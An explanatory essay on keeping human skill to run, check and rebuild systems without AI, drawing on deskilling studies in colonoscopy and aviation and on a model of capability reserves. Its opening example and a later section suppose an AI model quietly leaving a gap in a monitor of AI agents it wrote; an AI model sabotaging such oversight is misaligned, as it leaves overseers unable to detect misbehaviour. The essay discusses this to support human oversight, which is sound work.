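# Deliberately preserving the human capacity to operate and rebuild without AI

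## What is to be preserved and why it needs deliberate effort

As AI systems take over skilled work, the people who used to do it get less practice, and fewer newcomers learn it at all. One response is to keep some people able to run, check, or rebuild an important system without AI. Most of the methods for doing this predate AI. Aviation rules require airline pilots to have made recent take-offs and landings. Reactor operators in the United States must pass an operating test every year, and the country has kept its nuclear weapons designers in practice since it stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. Preserving human skill matters to AI safety because AI now writes most of the code at some of the companies that develop it, and the tools for keeping AI under control are largely code.

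Suppose a company's AI agents write software, and a monitoring program reads a log of every command they issue. The monitor flags suspicious commands, such as an attempt to copy passwords, and can suspend an agent's job. An AI model wrote the monitor, a second model reviewed the code, and an engineer approved it. The monitor has flagged nothing for three weeks. The agents may have behaved well, or the last update may have made the monitor skip one type of log entry, either by accident or because the model that wrote the update was pursuing some aim of its own. The staff have to decide whether they can trust the monitor.

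The staff could quickly ask another model, but they may doubt that model too. Without AI, they can read the logs and suspend jobs by hand for as long as the doubt lasts. They can also inspect the monitor by reading its code and feeding it commands it should flag, or write a second monitor from scratch and compare what the two flag.

### Operating, checking and rebuilding

Those options require separate capacities. Operating by hand means doing the system's job without the system, usually more slowly. Checking independently means finding out whether the system works correctly by a method that does not rely on it or on another system likely to share its faults. Rebuilding means making the system again from knowledge and materials that people hold themselves.

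Having one of these abilities does not give a person the others. A pocket calculator gives the square root of 7 as 2.6458. Somebody who never learned to extract a root can still check that on paper by multiplying 2.6458 by itself, which gives about 7.0003. A person who has learned the written method can also find the root without a calculator. Neither of them could design the calculator's chip, and the engineer who could may have forgotten the written method. The same is true of the monitor. An analyst who can spot a stolen password in a log may be unable to follow the monitor's code, and a reviewer who can find a fault in that code may be unable to write a replacement that keeps up with thousands of agents.

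Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, focus on verification capacity, which they define as people's ability to detect a specified error without the automated checker. In their example, a software team relies on a checker until it becomes unavailable, or until the software changes and some of the work falls outside the checker's validated range. Company policy says that experienced staff will review the changes instead. This policy is a fallback, a way for people to keep a system running, perhaps at a lower standard, when its automation is unavailable or they no longer trust it. Gan and Gan ask what establishes that the staff can still recognise the errors. Including reviewers in the process diagram does not establish this, and neither does the team's good record while the checker worked.

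A fallback can fail because of deskilling, the loss of a skill people once had because a machine now does the work that exercised it. For example, an engineer who used to write log-reading programs may no longer be able to do so unaided. A fallback can also fail because of supersession, where AI does work beyond what any human expert could do. If the monitor inferred an agent's intentions from patterns across billions of internal signals, the staff could not go back to doing that by hand, because people had never been able to do it.

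### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why fallbacks decay, comes from industrial psychology and deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but still leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators then have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

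Taking over requires manual skill and knowledge of the plant, and both depend on use. An experienced operator can move an output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Finer skills, such as timing, fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people readily recall only what they use often. They learn which strategies work by trying them and seeing the result, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practical exercises could replace this.

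Operators also lose track of the plant's current state. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to learn it, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Emergencies also call for unusual actions, so the person taking over needs more skill than normal operation requires but is likely to have less.

Watching is no easier, because even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The problem is worse when a company installs a computer because it weighs more factors faster than a person can, since no person can then verify its decisions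 as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, and the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

So ordinary work had served as the training, and automation removes it while leaving people responsible for abnormal situations. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. She also saw that the decay could stay hidden for a generation, because the first people to supervise an automated plant still relied on skills they had gained by running it manually. Their successors would never have those skills. She proposed a short spell of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted the training to teach general strategies. The operators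 at one plant she knew of had found their own remedy, which was to switch the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

The paper relies mostly on reasoning, supported by a handful of earlier studies; measurements of skill loss in cockpits and clinics came later. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that remedies such as training and written procedures can also enlarge the problem they are meant to solve, so having a training programme does not prove that the fallback works. The analogy with AI is also imperfect. An AI agent can diagnose many abnormal conditions that would have defeated a 1983 controller, and people may have to step in less often. But trouble in a plant usually shows up eventually in a temperature or a pressure, whereas a monitor that has stopped catching bad behaviour looks the same as one with nothing to catch.

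### How much of the work AI already does

In software, the ordinary work has moved to AI within about two years. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) report in *Managing the Human Fallback* that the share of new code at Google that AI generates and engineers approve rose from about half in late 2025 to about three-quarters in 2026.

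Such percentages depend heavily on what the company counts. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said earlier that the company had already reached 90%, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that this was true of a minority of teams and that the company-wide average for merged code was nearer 50%. Shares at other companies are probably lower. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Nobody has measured the share industry-wide.

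People have moved from writing code to reviewing it, and they are struggling to keep up. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms through some 300 million work records. After firms adopted AI agents, programmers produced more, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Anthropic likewise describes human review as a new bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to its codebase. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. That is a real gain, because people had missed all of those bugs, but the tool would have missed the other two-thirds as well. One employee reported writing no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I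 have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

None of these figures separately covers control infrastructure, meaning the software, hardware and procedures with which people monitor, restrict and shut down AI systems. It would be surprising if AI had not contributed to it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* summarises research by the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI on coding agents inside AI companies. It reports that these agents reach into production systems, research pipelines and potentially the systems that train and evaluate future models. A company that wanted to keep AI out of its monitors would have to build them differently from most of its software.

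The exception may be worth making, because a fault in control infrastructure is harder to discover than a fault in, say, billing software, where customers complain about wrong bills. The evidence that a monitor works comes mainly from tests and reviews, and if AI also wrote the tests and did the reviewing, all of it could share one blind spot. If the model had a motive for leaving a gap, asking it to search for gaps would prove little. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from independent sources. A model from another developer or a mathematical proof about a simple component could supply part of it. So could people who can read and attack the monitor without AI, if the work is still within human reach.

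### Why the capacity does not keep itself

An organisation can lose this capacity without anybody deciding to give it up. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a classification of the risks of AI agents at work, warns of slow and largely invisible deskilling even where the agent only assists a person. It rates 79% of the capability-erosion risks in its catalogue as limited in severity and at most 0.1% as critical. These ratings describe possible harms and do not measure how much skill workers have lost, but they suggest why managers would seldom make the problem a priority.

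Managers may accept a loss of skill even when they foresee it. In Gan and Gan's economic model, decision-makers who fully foresee the loss can still let skill decline, because practice reduces current output and a good checker makes each reviewer's own skill less valuable while the checker works. Singh and colleagues add that workers can take their skill to another employer, so the firm that paid for it may not benefit.

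The capacity does not come back when the AI is removed, either. *AI Debris* (2026), which examines what failed AI systems leave behind, uses the term "capability debris" for the shortage of skilled staff and the loss of confidence in human decisions that can remain after an organisation removes a system. Part of the loss is tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners pass on through shared work and that documents do not fully capture. The monitor's documentation may give its alarm threshold, but the reason an engineer once changed that threshold after a weekend of false alarms may exist only in the engineer's memory.

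### The Strategic Human Capacity Reserve

A position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Position: Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, treats the problem as a question of power. It argues that deskilling, in which people get worse at the tasks they delegate, and supersession, in which AI surpasses the best human experts, compound each other and could leave humanity disempowered in relation to AI. It defines "strategic resilience" as a society's ability to keep power over critical systems relative to advanced AI. It proposes a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve as a research direction, which it says would require threat modelling, skill measurement and policy development.

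The company with the silent monitor would need all of that work. It would use threat modelling to decide what to prepare for. If the AI provider goes offline for two days, the company needs people who can immediately operate by hand. If it suspects that a model tampered with the monitor, it needs people who can check. If it has to throw out a whole generation of AI-written tools, it needs people who can rebuild them, and a team trained only for the outage would be of little use. Skill measurement tests unaided performance, meaning how well people do a task without the AI they normally use. The company could plant known faults in a copy of the monitor and count how many its reviewers find without help. Policymakers have to decide who must hold a reserve, who pays for it and who inspects it, because a single firm captures only part of the benefit.

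Supersession is the hard case for the proposal because a reserve cannot preserve a skill that no human ever had. Bainbridge pointed to one way around this. If a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, she wrote, the computer has to reach them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even when this is not the most efficient way. For control infrastructure, that would mean choosing a monitor simple enough for people to audit over a better one that they could not.

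### Skills that people should let go

People have abandoned many skills and were mostly right to. Hardly anyone calculates square roots on paper now, and engineering has not suffered. Practice takes time that skilled people could spend on other work, and a policy of preserving every skill would waste most of that time.

Some writers on AI go further and see good in the exchange. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that people deciding what to delegate should in many respects give priority to systems that free up a lot of human judgement, and that people who lose technical skills may re-skill in humanistic ones. It concedes that there is no sure way to stop a narrow skill from withering if it is always the first to be delegated. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) sees the danger in unstructured delegation, where AI takes over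 evaluation and people's roles do not adapt, and does not regard deskilling as harmful in itself. Even the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an essay that urges regular practice without AI, objects chiefly to the pace of change, since the calculator took a generation to dull mental arithmetic while AI is changing expert work within months.

These objections defeat any general duty to preserve skills, but they leave room for particular cases, because the reasons it was safe to depend on calculators do not always apply. Many firms make calculators, so they will not all fail on the same day. Anyone who can multiply can catch a wrong square root. Plenty of engineers still understand the design, and a broken calculator seldom hurts anybody before its owner replaces it. The AI-written monitor may come from a single supplier and fail without warning, and its failure could cause harm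 well within the lead time, which is how long it takes to train people to do the task.

Anyone who wants to preserve a skill should therefore have to show that the automation might plausibly fail or lose people's trust, that the damage would come before anyone could retrain, and that no cheaper independent safeguard would do. Finding a planted fault in a monitor probably passes that test, but writing routine code by hand as an end in itself probably doesn't. Gan and Gan point out that keeping the ability to check does not require keeping every task that taught it, since simulations or designed exercises may replace production work. Whether they do has to be established for each task. If reviewers can stay good at reading code only by continuing to write some, the company will have to pay for the writing too.

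## How unaided skill changes when machines do the work

A reviewer who stops writing code may get worse at reading it, and the same concern applies to other skills when a machine takes over the work that exercised them. The most useful evidence comes from medicine and aviation, where professionals still do some of the work with the machine off and researchers can count their mistakes.

People can do badly without the machine for different reasons, which a single test score cannot distinguish. Suppose a reviewer misses a fault that the company planted in its monitor. She may have been able to find such faults five years ago and lost the skill since. She may have joined after AI agents took over the coding and never learned it. Or she may be able to find the fault but not have looked hard, because an automated reviewer had already passed the code. Gan and Gan add the expert who has kept the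 skill but has not followed the current situation. Refresher practice suits a lost skill, but a newcomer needs the whole training, and someone who has stopped looking may mainly need a different way of working.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The closest thing to a direct measurement of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

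Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Because a trial at the centres had the AI on some days and off on others, the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some in the three months before it arrived and the rest in the three months after. They were performed by 19 endoscopists who had each done more than 2,000 in their careers. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the AI arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

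The study compared results from before and after the AI arrived but had no control group of similar centres that never got it, so it cannot separate the AI's effect from that of other changes at the time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies, with and without AI, in the three months after it arrived, compared with 795 in the three months before. If the extra patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors hurried, the detection rate would have fallen without anybody losing skill. The researchers could not check whether the doctors hurried because they had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the tube, which is when doctors inspect the bowel.

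In the paper, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with the AI switched on, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. This makes the worry more serious, though the gap could be chance. If it is real, it might be because deskilled doctors were relying on an imperfect tool, or because the later patients had fewer adenomas.

The drop was also uneven. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 points, while the two centres that started at around 22% fell much less. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since an unusually high rate is often partly luck and tends to be lower when measured again. Detection fell by 15.1 points among the five women endoscopists, who started at 37.5%, and by only 2.9 points among the 14 men, a change well within the range of chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind,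 hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after.

Statistical adjustment helps a little in ruling out a change in the mix of patients. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, an economic study of professional liability, reports that the article now carries a correction restoring an omitted variable, the reason for the colonoscopy. In the regression that includes this variable along with the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI was introduced, with a confidence interval from 11% to 47%. But the variable only separates patients with alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, from everybody else, and the reason was unknown for 37% of the patients. The adjustment could therefore easily miss a change in which patients were having colonoscopies.

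Even if the decline was real, it could have been a decline in effort rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who regularly use AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In one of the letters that followed, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov pointed to an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when they had AI help, as if they were waiting for the machine's marks instead of searching. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the original article, described the change as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for example to making sure they have exposed the whole bowel wall. They considered this unsafe only when the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs for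 when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommended scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, and that rigorous trials were needed to determine whether the effect is real.

### What happened after the AI was gone

One way to tell a lost skill from a lapse of attention is to take the AI away altogether and keep measuring performance. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did this at three Norwegian clinics for *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. (Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.) Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor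 found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

The six experienced endoscopists scored 28.3% before the AI was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The seven less experienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then scored 36.3% without it. Their patients in the last phase were older and had different complaints. After the researchers adjusted for this, the less experienced doctors' final performance was about the same as at the start, so the AI had helped them while they used it but had no measurable lasting effect.

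This is the strongest contrary evidence so far, but it doesn't rule out deskilling. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. All seven were also gaining experience over well over a year, which could have hidden a loss. The measure ignores the smallest polyps, which are probably the easiest to miss. The Norwegian data show why the coarse adjustment in the Polish study matters. Before and during AI use, doctors found a polyp of this size in 56% of patients who came for follow-up after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those who came because of symptoms.

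The two studies may both be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes another reassuring study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years, over more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. They found no decline in performance without AI, and doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more improved. The study took place at a single centre, with developers of the AI on the research team, and doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to the AI.

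So the colonoscopy evidence gives some support to the idea that doctors perform worse unaided while they keep using AI on other days, but rather little to the idea that experienced doctors suffer a lasting loss of skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, graded the evidence similarly even without counting the Norwegian trial, calling it a signal that does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. A temporary dip still matters when doctors are the fallback, because if the AI fails, the hospital depends on how well they perform that day, even if they would recover later.

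### What pilots keep and what they forget

Flying an airliner, unlike spotting polyps, takes many skills, and they fade at different rates. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer showed this in 1971, long before the modern automated cockpit. They trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps remained, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations.

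Airline pilots fly constantly but leave most of the work to the automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether the same split appears in these pilots. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. In some runs the pilots flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls. Only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised flying like that.

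The pilots were a little rusty but had mostly kept their ability to fly by hand. On the arrival, flying from the basic instruments, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments and off altitude on five. During the busy few minutes when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, those steering by hand with the flight director on missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds. But serious errors were few, and pilots who had practised recently did no better than those who hadn't.

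The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight computer, which normally works out the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map, and left them with radio beacons and paper charts. All but one could still tune a beacon. But seven misjudged by two nautical miles or more where they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart but then failed to descend to it. Only one of the 16 finished without any such error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but had trouble knowing where they were and what came next.

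Casner and colleagues then disabled the automatic failure warnings without telling the pilots and made instruments give false readings. Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged, five pilots never compared it with the cockpit's other altimeters, and all five drifted off their altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off four times or more. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better. The researchers suggest that such training may cover a few familiar failures without preparing pilots for the rest.

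Every couple of minutes, an experimenter had also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the flight computer on, compared with 5% with it off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Perhaps pilots keep their skills only if they follow along while the automation flies. But the same correlations would appear if less able pilots were more prone to mind-wandering, and with only 16 pilots the estimates are imprecise.

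The study also does not measure loss directly. Nobody had tested these pilots on the same tasks before their years with automation, so a pilot who navigated badly in the simulator may always have been mediocre at it. The copilot, who was acting a part for the experiment, carried out instructions but withheld the advice a real colleague would give, which made the job harder than on a normal flight. The result is still believable because it matches the 1971 experiment, which did include before-and-after measurements.

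Studies of manual handling have used larger samples. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Gan and Gan report that recent flight practice predicted the pilots' performance more strongly than total flight experience or time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found a similar link between recent flying and performance. Pilots who fly by hand more often may also differ in the aircraft and routes they fly, so these studies cannot prove that practice causes the better performance. Still, a company has good reason not to treat a long career as a substitute for recent practice. The studies also qualify the reassuring part of Casner's result, because manual skill that is good enough to avoid serious errors can still vary with use.

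Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated, non-AI system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Never learning it in the first place

The pilots in the simulator had all learned to navigate by radio beacon when they were young. Somebody who starts work alongside a capable AI may never learn a comparable skill. This is easier to study with randomised experiments than deskilling is, because learning takes hours or weeks, while a skill can take years to decay.

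In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to do a coding task with a programming library they had to learn. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards about what they had learned, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to Scientific American. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. How they used the assistant also made a difference, so the result does not show that every kind of AI help harms learning.

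The experiment covers one short task and a quiz straight after it. An engineer who used the library every day for a month might well catch up. The material was new to the participants, so a lower score means they learned less. The experiment didn't test whether experienced engineers lose what they already know.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a bigger experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics in class. A control group used only their usual books and notes, another group used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and a third used a tutor version that gave hints designed with teachers and withheld the answers. Then they all sat an exam without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group during practice but 17% lower on the exam. Those with the tutor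 version scored 127% higher during practice and about the same on the exam.

Students did better in the practice sessions with both kinds of AI, but only the exam showed that one had done harm and the other had produced no detectable learning gain. The less experienced endoscopists in Norway seem similar to the students with the tutor, as they did better with the AI and returned to their starting level without it. Adults training for a profession may fare differently, because they have more time and stronger reasons to learn than students studying school mathematics over a few sessions. But a manager who sees only the work that juniors produce with AI can't tell from it whether their unaided skill is improving.

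### Deferring to the machine

A person can also have the skill and not use it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to rate mammograms using an AI's suggestions, some of them wrong. Bauer reports that inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. People don't forget how to read a mammogram from one image to the next, so these readers could do the task but let the AI's answer override their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias.

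Experience offers only partial protection against automation bias. In a 2010 review cited by Gan and Gan, Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as novices, and reported that training and instructions had not prevented it. In a more recent randomised trial, according to Sánchez, wrong advice from an AI model misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

Deference therefore needs a separate test from the ability to find faults. A company can test that ability by switching the AI off and giving its reviewers faulty code. It can test whether they would contradict the AI by leaving it on and making it approve some faulty code. A reviewer could score well with the AI off and still approve almost everything when it is on. More unaided practice might do little for that reviewer. It might help more to have her record her own verdict before she sees the AI's, although none of these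 studies tested that.

### What to practise first, and how often

The evidence best supports giving priority to practising the thinking part of the job, which includes noticing that something is abnormal, working out what is wrong, keeping track of the system's state and deciding what to do next. These were the skills that decayed in 1971 and failed in the 747 simulator. Similarly, a 1998 review of skill-retention research by Arthur and colleagues found that skill decayed faster in cognitive and accuracy-based tasks than in physical ones. Handling skills can go longer between practice sessions, but Casner and colleagues warn that this holds only for people who once learned them thoroughly, so it would stop being true if airlines cut back on basic flying in initial training.

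For software, this would put diagnosis ahead of routine coding. The staff responsible for the silent monitor should practise checking raw logs for anything it has missed, and tracing the reason through its code, before they practise writing standard programs by hand. This extrapolates from aircraft to code, but the engineers who learned with AI were weakest at diagnostic questions.

The exercises should include faults that people have not met before. Pilots who had rehearsed puzzling readings did not perform measurably better in the simulator, and a reviewer who sees the same planted bugs every year will mostly get better at finding those particular bugs.

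The studies give only rough limits on how often people need to practise. In 1971, pilots showed a significant loss of cognitive skill after four months without flying, and the loss may have begun much earlier, since the researchers tested only at four months. If the Polish result is real, doctors' unaided detection fell within about three months, even though they were still doing some colonoscopies without AI. A yearly exercise therefore looks too infrequent for diagnostic skills. Practising every one to three months is a reasonable starting guess, but none of these studies compared practice schedules, so an organisation should adjust the interval by testing its own people. Mathematical models of skill decay can refine the guess once someone has measured how fast a particular skill fades.

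Newcomers have to do enough of the work without AI, or with an AI that withholds the answer, to acquire the skill in the first place; scheduled refreshers are not enough. Only an unaided test reliably shows that they have acquired it. They probably need to write some code to learn how to check it. It is still unclear whether regular diagnosis alone would be enough to maintain that ability in engineers who wrote code for ten years before AI agents arrived.

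## How much practice and how large a reserve are needed

Practising every one to three months is only a starting guess, and it leaves open how skilled people have to be. An organisation that relies on its staff when the automation fails needs a capability reserve, meaning human skill kept above what daily work requires. The size of the reserve should depend on which errors people must catch, how fast their skill fades, and how long it takes to train more people. Gan and Gan combine these factors in one model. Their worked examples use invented numbers, so a real organisation can't use them to decide how much skill to hold, but it can use the model to identify what it would have to measure.

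### Scoring a reviewer

Suppose the company gives a reviewer 200 changes to its monitor's code, 100 with a planted fault and 100 without. Her hit rate is the share of faulty changes she rejects, and her false-alarm rate is the share of clean ones she rejects. The hit rate means little by itself, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the two rates. Each change arouses some degree of suspicion, and the reviewer rejects those above her threshold. Faulty changes arouse more suspicion on average, but some clean ones look bad and some faulty ones look fine. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the distance between the two peaks, counted in standard deviations, measures how well she can tell the groups apart. Psychologists call this distance d′ (d-prime):

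d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who catches half the faults with a 5% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 1.645. If she lowers her threshold until she rejects 20% of clean changes, she will catch 79% of the faults, but her d′ stays the same because she is no better at telling faults from clean changes.

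An automated checker also has a d′. When the checker and the reviewer use independent evidence, their squared d′ values add, because d′ squared is proportional to precision and combining independent noisy measurements adds their precision. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, the ability people have without special training contributes 0.25, the staff's trained skill adds 2.46, and the checker adds 6.25. The total is 8.96, so d′ is about 2.99, and the staff and checker together catch 91.1% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Without the checker, the total is 2.71, and the staff catch 50% at the same false-alarm rate.

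The sum is too optimistic if the reviewer and the checker share blind spots, for instance because both trust the same faulty documentation.

### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

Gan and Gan simulate three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each pays for practice and training, bears the full harm of every error it misses, and chooses how much to practise and train to minimise its total expected cost. Skill fades by 15% per period unless people replenish it. The checker is down 20% of the time. Each working period has a 3% chance of being followed by an outage, and outages last about eight periods on average. Every figure in the table comes from a simulation that starts after the checker has worked for a long time.

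| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Trained skill (d′ squared) | Errors caught with checker working | Errors caught as outage begins | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker catches nearly everything until the checker fails. Its staff then catch little more than the 12.6% that untrained people would catch.

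The organisation with the best checker lets skill decline because extra skill adds little while the checker works. For staff with the middle organisation's skill of 2.46, Gan and Gan's formula implies that one more unit of skill raises detection from 72% to 79% alongside the weakest checker, but only from 99.6% to 99.7% alongside the best. During an outage the same unit would raise detection from 50% to 61%, but outages are too uncommon for the organisation to find the extra skill worth paying for. Averaged over a long history, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During outages, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%.

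The last column looks reassuring mainly because training in this simulation takes effect after one period. An organisation that needs a year to train a reviewer would stay near the bottom for much longer.

The result also depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Some tools make an expert more valuable, perhaps by pointing to oddities that only an expert can interpret, and improving such a tool could justify more training. A very strict limit on false alarms can have a similar effect. If reviewers may reject only 1% of clean changes, a fault has to look extremely suspicious before anyone acts on it, so a little evidence from the reviewer or the checker may achieve nothing without evidence from the other. Gan and Gan prove that this can happen only when the false-alarm limit is below about 2.3% and fewer than half of the faults are detected. A checker that lets untrained people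 catch at least half of the errors will still reduce the skill that the organisation chooses to keep.

### Skill that lasts until help arrives

Reserve staff must start with more skill than the minimum, because training that begins only once the checker fails comes too late for the first decisions.

Let K be the trained skill needed to meet the detection target during an outage, q the share of skill that survives each period, and L the lead time, counted from the start of the outage until new training first takes effect. The existing staff have to cover the period in which the outage begins and the L − 1 periods after it. If they start with skill S, they have S × q to the power L − 1 left in the last of those periods. That has to be at least K, so

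S ≥ K / q^(L−1)

With a survival rate of 0.9 and a lead time of four periods, a staff that starts at exactly the target, K, falls to 0.9K, 0.81K and then 0.729K, missing the target in three of the four periods. To avoid this, it must start at K divided by 0.729, or about 1.372K. It then falls to 1.235K, 1.111K and finally K, just before the new training takes effect.

The extra 37% applies to K, which is measured in d′ squared, so it does not mean 37% more reviewers. If the target is to catch 90% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate, the team needs a d′ of 2.926, or 8.56 when squared. Subtracting the untrained 0.25 leaves a K of 8.31. Multiplying that by 1.372 gives 11.4, which corresponds to catching about 96% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. A team that catches exactly 90% of errors on the day the checker fails is therefore already too weak.

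The survival rate matters a great deal when training is slow. If a period is a month and a new reviewer takes a year to train, a monthly loss of 2% requires 1.25K, but a monthly loss of 10% requires 3.2K. With the same 90% target, 3.2K would mean catching more than 99.9% of errors unaided, which is hardly realistic for subtle faults in code. An organisation in that position has to slow the loss through regular practice or keep bringing in trainees, because it can't stockpile enough skill.

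Gan and Gan's general version of the rule counts trainees who are already due to qualify during the outage. The simple version also assumes that nobody gains skill from checking by hand while the checker is down. That is probably too pessimistic for long outages, when staff would get plenty of practice.

A harder problem is that the rule counts time only from when people know the checker has failed. If the silent monitor has been skipping log entries for three weeks, even an excellent reserve has done nothing, because nobody called on it. So the company has to keep testing the monitor as well as the people.

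### Lowest expected cost or a guaranteed minimum

The simulated organisations minimise expected loss, so they weight the harm from each kind of failure by how likely it is. A rare outage therefore justifies little spending, even if it would be terrible. A detection floor instead requires the organisation to be able to catch a stated share of errors whenever an outage happens, however unlikely the outage is.

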